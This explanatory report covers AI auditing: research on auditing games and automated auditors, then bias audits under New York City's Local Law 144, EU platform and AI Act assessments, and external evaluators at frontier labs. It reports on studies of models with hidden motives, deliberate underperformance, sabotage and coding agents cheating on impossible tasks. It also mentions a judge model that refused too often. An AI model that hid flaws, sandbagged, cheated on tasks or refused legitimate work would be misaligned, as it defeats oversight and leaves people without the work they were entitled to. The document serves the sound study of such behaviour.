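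Some test models barely show the flaw that auditors are meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 13 of the smaller models that came with AuditBench, only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour when checked against criteria set in advance. If an auditor finds no flaw in a model that hardly shows one, the organisers will count a miss, though an ordinary observer might consider the finding correct. This problem affects the smaller models but not the main results in the table, for which researchers had confirmed that every target showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did.

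Auditors in a game also have reason to expect a flaw. The four human teams knew their system had one, which probably made them persistent. A reviewer who has found nothing three weeks into a routine audit may give up sooner.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's staff or research fellows took part in every game described so far. Companies have an interest in showing that their audits work, and an organiser who chooses the flaw, the tools and the auditors can unintentionally make a game easy. Bowman was both the auditor in the sabotage game and an author of the study. The researchers did publish plenty of unflattering results, such as the 13% and the two missed saboteurs, and outsiders can rerun AuditBench because its models are public. An employer would still learn more from a game in which an independent body prepared the models and kept the answers secret.

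Evidence from outside Anthropic is less encouraging. In an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, auditors couldn't reliably identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the comparison. In it, people alone, machines alone and mixed teams would audit the same set of flawed and clean models with equal access and time, and researchers would count both misses and false alarms. The human teams, the July 2025 auditors and Bowman's audit had different tasks, so ranking them by success rate would be misleading.

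### Who checks the automated auditor?

An automated auditor's results can depend on its instructions as much as on the model it audits. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether AI coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, and varied only the auditor's background material. When the auditor had a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 10 for one auditor-target pair, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When it had records of the target's earlier behaviour, the score rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the test those records came from was enough to produce most of this increase.

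An auditor could therefore report that the same agent behaves well or that it cheats habitually, depending on the briefing. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect for flattery or for compliance with harmful requests, so the problem may not be general. But auditors would have to try several briefings to find out, and readers should be suspicious of an audit report that gives a single score from one briefing.

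Safety filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as an auditor in some of the tests of harmful requests. The researchers also replaced their first choice of judge, Claude Sonnet 5, with a panel of three other models because it refused too often. The three models agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, which is within the range that human reviewers achieve.

Adding a second automated auditor is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on whether the two miss the same things. If one misses a share m₁ of violations and the other a share m₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

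m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two auditors each miss 20% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss 4%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same claims. That correlation would double the share that both auditors miss to 8%. If the hiring assistant commits 1,000 violations a day, 80 would get past both auditors instead of 40. In the worst case, the second auditor catches nothing that the first missed, and both miss 20%.

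The same study found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but didn't reduce the blind spot, although many people recommend choosing the second auditor from a different company. This could happen if the second auditor is less accurate. Under the formula, if it misses 40% of violations instead of 20%, the pair still misses 8%, even when its errors are completely independent. An employer may therefore gain more from a second auditor that misses fewer violations than from one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

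A second auditor's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain run by six AI agents, put a fault into one step and asked another model, the auditor, to find that step. In runs where none of the agents had suspected the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time when it read the agents' reports, compared with 20% for guessing. The same auditor found it 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents. When Arslan deleted the line in each report where the agent named the step it suspected, the auditor's accuracy with the reports rose to 45.2%.

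Deleting the line lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% in runs where an agent had suspected the right step. Hiding the first auditor's conclusion is therefore worthwhile only if that conclusion is wrong often enough. But a second auditor that mostly repeats the first isn't much of a check. Companies that have one model approve another's summary should include some summaries they know to be wrong, to test whether the second model is mostly repeating the first.

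The tools also need checking. Anthropic says that its natural language autoencoders sometimes produce false sentences, and that its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) calls such tools common in pre-release audits and reports that rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for a short period at the end of training made the sentences more accurate. Doing so throughout training made the output vague. The method works on claims that a judge can check against the text the model was reading. Claims about the model's motives, which auditors most want to rely on, can't be checked this way.

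People can check an automated judge by labelling a sample of the same cases. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity. Its two AI judges assessed 21,600 responses and agreed on 96.3% of those that both could judge. Three people then labelled 1,000 of the responses under the same rules. Agreement was lowest on the covert prompts, both among the people and between the people and the AI judges. Human labels are therefore least reliable in the cases where the AI judges most need checking.

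### Dividing the work

Machines have an advantage in producing tests and reading the results, and people are supposed to supply the judgement. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this division of labour with 71 students, most of whom had no experience of attacking AI systems. Each student looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes without help and for 12 minutes with three AI assistants, which suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted the report. Half the students started with the assistants and half without.

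The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Some of the gain seems to have come from learning, because attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had suggestions, compared with 4.4% when they had none. Students also tried a wider range of attacks. But 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either condition, and some said that the suggestions had made their own ideas more alike.

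The students used much less judgement than the design intended. The software flagged a possible failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 264 of those the student reported the same type of failure. Students submitted 150 of the software's 160 draft reports unchanged. One student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

The chatbot had no planted flaws, so nobody knows how many of the failures were real. Students decided whether an attack had succeeded, with the software's help in the assisted condition. With help, they rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% without it. They may have found worse failures, or the software may have led them to see ordinary answers as alarming. Park and colleagues acknowledge that experts could have separated the two explanations by judging the same conversations without knowing which students had help.

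Bowman used Petri's scores to choose which transcripts to read, then formed his own view, while the students were given a machine's finished opinion and had to decide whether to object. He was also an expert with two hours, and they were beginners with 12 minutes, so the design of the audits may not explain why the results differed. But that explanation fits the evidence on deference described earlier, and it suggests how to audit the hiring assistant. Software should generate the test applications and rank the exchanges by how suspicious they look. A person should then read the raw exchanges at the top of the list, plus some from further down, and record a verdict before seeing the software's.

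This arrangement also gives people the job of overseeing the automated auditor. Park and colleagues interviewed four specialists who evaluate AI in online retail, and one said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The specialists wanted to know when someone had last updated the automated auditor's attacks, whether it kept producing similar ones, and whether they could replay a successful attack after a repair. An employer could answer some of these questions by running an auditing game regularly. If the hiring assistant's auditor always gets a few doctored copies among the real ones, the employer can see whether the auditor is catching a smaller share of the doctored ones as models change.

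### What the results imply for Necessity and Sufficiency

Automated auditors found hidden motives, secret loyalties and one of the saboteurs without human help, so Necessity is false if it means that only people can discover misconduct. But Jamal and others who defend Necessity mostly mean that only people can judge whether conduct is wrong, and the games hardly test this. The organisers had decided in advance that sabotage and invented citations were faults, so the auditors only had to find them. They never had to judge whether a question about step-free access was intrusive or considerate.

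Someone could build a game from such cases, but the people who wrote its answer key would have to agree. If they did, the game could score a machine against their answers, and a good score would count against Necessity for cases of that kind. The game can't show that either side judges better when thoughtful people disagree about a case.

The results count against the general claim that human audits are sufficient. The human team without training data consisted of researchers who had a cooperative developer, knew the model was flawed and had a clue about one of its habits, and they still failed. Most audits of hiring software have far less favourable conditions. All three teams with good access succeeded in the same test, which supports the narrower claim that competent people with such access can find a serious hidden flaw. Showing with 95% confidence that such teams miss fewer than one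 flaw in ten would take 29 successes in a row, each by a team that had never heard the answer.

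## What audits required by law have found and missed

The organisers of an auditing game want a fair test of whether the auditors can find the flaw, but a company legally required to undergo an audit may prefer that nobody finds anything, because the report could become evidence against it in court. Lawmakers in New York City and the European Union have required audits anyway, and researchers have examined the first results.

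### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of its effects. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer that uses a covered tool to fill a job at a New York office must have an independent audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

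The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If the employer with the hiring assistant gives its ranking 30% of the weight, an interview 35% and a written test 35%, the law doesn't apply. A second employer that gives the same assistant's ranking 40% and the others 30% each needs an audit, but an applicant has no way to tell the two employers apart.

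Almost anyone can be the auditor, because the city keeps no list of approved auditors and asks only for objective and impartial judgement. It excludes people who work for the employer or the vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. A vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, but the employer is still responsible for ensuring that the audit was done.

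The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor does not have to calculate them for age or disability, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the tool accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

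Few employers interview as many as half of their applicants, so an impact ratio based on the median score can hide a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and those are 150 men and 50 women, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

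Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. The guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer must publish its ratio on time, whatever the ratio is, and one that publishes a ratio of 0.3 on time has complied.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* tested the law from the applicant's side. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice telling applicants about the tool. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

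Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The students found no audit report for about 95% of these employers, but that doesn't show that any particular one broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such software, or may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Others may have posted a report where the students didn't find it, or sent their notices by email. And some may be breaking the law because they have never heard of it, are using the tool while they look for an auditor, or had an audit done and didn't publish the result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Nobody knows how many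 employers use a covered tool, so the share of them that comply can't be calculated.

There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. The 18 reports included 13 different ones, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But people who work in auditing said in interviews for a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the researchers don't know why.

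Withholding a report could also be cheaper than publishing it. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, a single continuous violation costs $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff.

### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, a study presented in 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated processing.

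In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study's figure of nine low ratios out of 386 counts individual ratios instead of audits, so the two findings can be compatible. The 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one. Real ratios aren't independent, so this comparison is only rough, but it shows why one ratio below 0.8 is weak evidence against a tool when the audit reports dozens. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group advanced at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

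The law requires each group's rate to be compared with that of the group with the highest rate, so an impact ratio can't exceed 1. But 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently, mostly over which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more of these applicants than of those the auditor could count. The city doesn't let auditors infer the missing details, so they leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and a further x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

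s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 known members of a group, and the most selected group's rate is 50%. The reported ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants belonged to the same group but didn't state their race, the group's actual rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27, depending on how many of the 50 the tool selected.

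On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%. Even then, an audit's headline number leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and the department has set no requirements for that data. About one report in six used it. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, whatever the hiring tool does, so that audit was almost certain to show no bias. Another used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

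Real records can mislead too, because the rules let auditors pool them across employers and kinds of job. An employer can normally rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed data, but its share may be tiny. If most employers in the pool interview 40% of applicants and one interviews 5%, the pooled ratio may poorly describe what happens at that one. Several large employers' reports on one vendor's tools contained many identical figures and seem to come from the same calculations.

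Companies still described the results confidently. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases". One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

### How the city checked

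The city was supposed to catch at least some of these faults. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the department's first two years of enforcement had been ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

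Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI, a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The gap between the Comptroller's 17 and the department's one shows that the department's review was shallow. It doesn't show that 17 violations took place, because the Comptroller called them only potential violations.

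The department took its 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Its review therefore could not have found an employer that used a hiring tool but published no audit.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department's guidance also asks people to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant would normally learn from the notice. Applicants who never received a notice are therefore the least likely to have these details, although they have the clearest grounds for complaint.

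The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is hard to rely on, because most of the test callers couldn't reach it and it had reviewed only companies that publish. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency had received few complaints and would continue to take an "education-first approach". She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration which passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Those limits explain a good deal, but the city's technology office had agreed to help assess the tools, and the Comptroller found that the department had hardly used that help.

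### What changed in 2026

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it would fix the complaint line, train staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Without the steps it declined, the department would still learn little about employers that publish nothing, so those steps seem more important than the ones it accepted.

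New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since changed leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, under *Local Law No. 25* (2026). These changes make penalties more likely, provided the department starts to look for violations that nobody has complained about.

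Connecticut has passed a law derived partly from New York's but without the bias audit, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, employers must tell applicants about the hiring tool, what it is for and what data it uses. Courts hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias, so an employer could test in private and produce the results only if they helped its case.

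### The yearly audits of large platforms

In the EU, it is much clearer whether an audit took place. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, and the reports go to the European Commission, which can act on them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first published reports on four social media platforms, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another firm, KPMG, audited TikTok. The paper compares how the auditors handled three legal duties.

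| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported validating how the platform separates minors from adults, with no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on protection of minors, because of Commission proceedings |
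| Target no ads by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Relied on a contract that makes others responsible for the data | Tested that software blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

The auditors reached positive conclusions for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it couldn't tell whether the platform complied. Solarova and colleagues see this as inconsistent, since the other platforms were about as difficult to check. KPMG's answer looks like the right one for an auditor without enough evidence. The positive conclusions are more troubling, especially the one on minors at Facebook and Instagram. The law applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. The auditors took that to mean the age a user types in, so they didn't have to ask whether the platform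 could recognise a twelve-year-old who claims to be twenty.

EY looked at YouTube's recommendations and KPMG tested TikTok's keyword filter, so the auditors didn't rely on company documents alone. But all the audits followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, under which auditors mostly inspect records, question staff, watch procedures and repeat some of them. These methods can establish that a safeguard exists on the day of the visit, but they are less informative about a recommender system that keeps retraining. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential ones may contain more technical detail.

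Trusting a platform's explanations of its own system can be a mistake. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never posted a comment, the reason given was "You commented on similar videos".

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test behaviour directly, by having software pose as users and record what the platform shows them. For instance, an auditor could open accounts with stated ages of 15 and 25, have them watch the same football videos, and compare the advertisements. Other accounts could claim to be 25 but behave like schoolchildren. If those accounts received advertisements matched to their interests, the auditor would know that the platform's protection depends on children telling the truth about their age. The software could repeat the test every week, answering the objection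 that the platform has changed since the last audit.

The case for such tests is strong, but they wouldn't have settled everything in the table. The Act doesn't define profiling and researchers have no agreed measure of it, so somebody would still have to decide when an advertisement matches a user too closely. Choices about the simulated accounts, such as how long each session lasts, can also change the conclusion. An auditor who sees only advertisements can't tell which data the platform used to choose them, so somebody has to inspect the system as well.

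### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits, the company does the assessment itself, and no outside review is required. Under the procedure in Article 43 and Annex VI, the vendor of the hiring assistant would check its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration that the product conforms.

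Fewer cases require an outside check. A company that sells a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied officially recognised standards. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to do assessments. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

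The Act does close one of New York's loopholes. A system on the list that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, so the vendor couldn't avoid that classification by arguing that recruiters give the ranking little weight. The Act also places the main duties on the vendor, which knows more about the product than the employer does. But the vendor reviews its own documents, so the review is not an independent audit.

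Nobody can yet say what these assessments will find or miss. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What a better auditor could cure

An audit required by law can fail to protect anyone because it never took place, because the auditors asked too narrow a question, or because nobody acted on the findings. Better auditors would help with the second problem under New York's law, which has a poor record, but much less with the other two.

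An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its software never hires an auditor, so the auditor's skill makes no difference. A stricter auditor could make things worse, because an employer that expects an embarrassing ratio has more reason to cut the ranking's weight from 40% to 30% or withhold the report. Lawmakers have to fix this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. The city could go further and require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, so that filing neither would be a violation.

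Of the problems with these audits, auditors could do most to fix the narrow questions. New York's required calculations are only a minimum, so an auditor is free to report the impact ratio at the employer's real cut-off, show how much missing data could change it, and refuse to audit random numbers. The rules for platform audits leave even more room, since they require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence without prescribing how to collect it. EY could have run tests with simulated children's accounts under current law. But an auditor can't add much that the client refuses to pay for or supply data for, and no refinement of the impact ratio will show whether the assistant measures what a job requires.

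If nobody acts on an audit's findings, a better auditor can only make them harder to ignore. The Comptroller's staff did careful work and identified 17 possible violations, but the department still declined to investigate them all. Local Law 144 also does not stop an employer from using a tool whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5. Lawmakers could require the employer to justify the disparity or stop using the tool, but that would give employers a stronger reason to avoid the audit. Such a rule would work only if employers could no longer decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

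## Who may audit, who pays them and whether there are enough of them

Under New York's law, the employer or the vendor chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies the data. Commercial audits of AI usually work this way, and the arrangement can distort the published record even when every auditor is honest. Suppose the hiring assistant has a fault that should make it fail, and any competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing that fault. A vendor that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of a clean report, but one that privately hires up to five in turn and publishes the first clean report has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5, if the auditors' errors are independent). Readers would see a competent audit that found nothing, without seeing any earlier audits that found the fault.

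An auditor who fails a client's product may not get next year's contract. This could be one reason Gerchick and colleagues found a New York auditor with no published failures, although clients may have withheld failing reports.

The client can also narrow the scope of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls, then accepts a narrow contract to evaluate them and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the example is realistic.

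An auditor who gives a wrong opinion may not have to compensate the people it harms. A nurse whom the assistant rejects after a careless audit has no contract with the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that accountants who had approved an insolvent company's accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on those accounts, because otherwise almost anyone might sue. Courts have since differed, but the nurse's claim looks weaker than the lender's, because the lender had at least read the accounts.

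The remaining reason for an auditor to be careful is its reputation. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had as much reputation to lose as any auditor, but it still approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding huge debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen the next year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* presents this as a reason for confidence, because an auditor that one fraud can destroy has good reason to be careful. In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors' work.

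### The White House accord and three state laws

Nothing comparable governs audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers a company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else. The two-page accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

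The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise on auditing by signing a contract with an auditor by 31 December.

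It is also odd that the deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that an audit would presumably apply. The company writes those standards itself. The auditor's job is unclear too. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants the auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring can go on for years without producing a finding, whereas the accord asks for an assessment of whether controls work.

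Desai's main complaint is that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The controls also concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other people's systems, so an auditor could find every control working and learn nothing about how the model treats job applicants.

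Three states have gone further, at least on paper. The table draws on Transparency Coalition's account of their laws. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills, so it isn't a neutral judge of these laws.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who may audit | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Safety controls at six companies | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | Qualifications, conflicts of interest, when the audit must finish |
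| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of developers of frontier (most capable) models | An independent third party | Much of the standard, since each developer writes its own safety framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | Only people and firms on a state register | The standards, which working groups have yet to write |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Nobody yet | Nearly everything, until legislators pass another bill |

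Of these laws, only the one in Illinois makes a developer commission an audit. That law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also sets rules on what auditors can see and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. If auditors mainly check that a developer follows its own framework, a company that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

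California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. The standards and procedures for those auditors will come later, from working groups that SB 813 requires a state agency to bring together. Until the groups finish, the register can show who is auditing, which New York City has never known, but not much about whether they are competent. The ban could also reach well beyond frontier models, since an audit of the hiring assistant would presumably count as an AI audit.

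Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme under a new or existing agency. Legislators could consider a bill early in 2027.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies. He gave a good reason for it when he wrote of Anthropic's own long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a remark that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

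On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun hosting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. The company can redact confidential information, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

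Chiodo thinks giving evaluators a desk at the AI company is itself a problem. He told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays make friends, and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever the written terms. Chiodo audits AI companies and Edwards directs a consultancy, so both have a professional interest in how the field develops, but neither interest obviously explains the objection.

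Chiodo says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but auditors who spend months talking to people will probably come to like some of them, which can weaken their independence. In financial auditing, US law addresses this by requiring the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. An evaluator of AI systems could rotate its staff faster than that if it had enough of them.

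Gyges (2026) is a harsher critic and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free model access that Gyges values at millions of dollars. He also traces $10 million of its funding through the RAND Corporation to a foundation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. He rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, because a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

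Gyges is right on that last point. Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement, so METR depends on the company's goodwill in a way that a bank supervisor doesn't. His claims about money are harder to weigh. METR relies on donations, refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. These safeguards don't remove the friendships or the free access, but the evidence so far doesn't look like capture. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. That is too early to test Chiodo's concern, which is about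 the arrangement's effects after a year.

Redaction has already limited what auditors can publish. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

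An outsider therefore knows what METR concluded, and how much of the argument is missing, but can't check the argument. Redactions mattered far less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The two assessments addressed different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, evaluators who see more of a company's secrets will probably rely more on evidence they can't publish. Readers then have to trust the evaluators instead of the evidence, so the evaluators' independence becomes more important as their access improves.

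OpenAI's version is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. Each gets the access its assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo's terms on redaction resemble Anthropic's, with the unusual addition that Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined.

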